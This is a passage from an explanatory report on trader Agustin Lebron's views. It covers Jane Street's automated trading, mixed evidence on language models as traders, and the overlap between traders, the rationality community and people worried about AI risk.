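Jane Street has automated much of the work since Lebron wrote his book. Its undated recruiting text, *Frontier Research for Quantitative Trading*, describes most of the firm's trading as "fully automated", though some opportunities still need quick human decisions. Its traders also build models and look for the next thing to automate. This is closer to the view that people should design the system than to the view that they should supervise every trade. The firm also advertises tens of thousands of GPUs, the chips used to train AI models. They show how much it is investing in AI, but not how much its people still add to its profits.

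The evidence on language models is mixed. The McCombs commentary cites a paper that found their trading performance fell by at least half outside the period used to develop or test them. One reason is that the models were trained on years of explanations of why prices moved, so they can seem to predict events that their training data already described. The commentary predicts that larger models won't fix this, but the tests don't show that adding a person would help. Bloomberg's *The Messy, Booming, Unproven World of AI-Powered Day Trading* (2026) describes a software engineer, Jake Nesler, who trained a trading bot on his own instincts. In its first week it didn't chase a jump in Nvidia's shares, which saved him an estimated $10,000, but one good decision could easily be luck. A proper test of Lebron's claim would compare people, computers and the two together on the same trades, for long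 enough to tell skill from chance.

### The rationality community and AI risk

Lebron and Patel also spent nearly 12 minutes, the longest segment in the episode, on the overlap between traders and the rationality community, a loose group of people who try to reason more accurately and correct their own biases. Many of them read blogs such as LessWrong and Astral Codex Ten. The machine-made summary attributes the overlap to shared values and an interest in rational decisions. It also mentions effective altruism, a related movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources.

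Lebron's book shows some of this overlap. In it, he recommends Bayesian statistics and refers readers to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer in the rationality community. Yudkowsky is also known for arguing that advanced AI could kill everyone, but Lebron cites him on statistics, which doesn't show whether Lebron agrees with him about AI.

The published descriptions of Lebron's interviews and the reviews of his book do not mention any views he holds on AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), catastrophic risk or AI governance. They also include no public statement by him about AI dated after 2022. He has posted on Twitter, now X, as @AgustinLebron3, and may have said more there.

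Some of the ideas about AI in the Astral Codex Ten review are the reviewer's own rather than Lebron's. The reviewer, who admits to not being an expert, suggests that much work on alignment uses generative models that assume a certain probability of doom and work backwards from it. The reviewer also compares people who expect AI to keep improving with traders who bet on a trend, and people who expect progress to level off with traders who bet against one. The reviewer ends the discussion of machines by wondering whether recent progress in AI had changed Lebron's mind.
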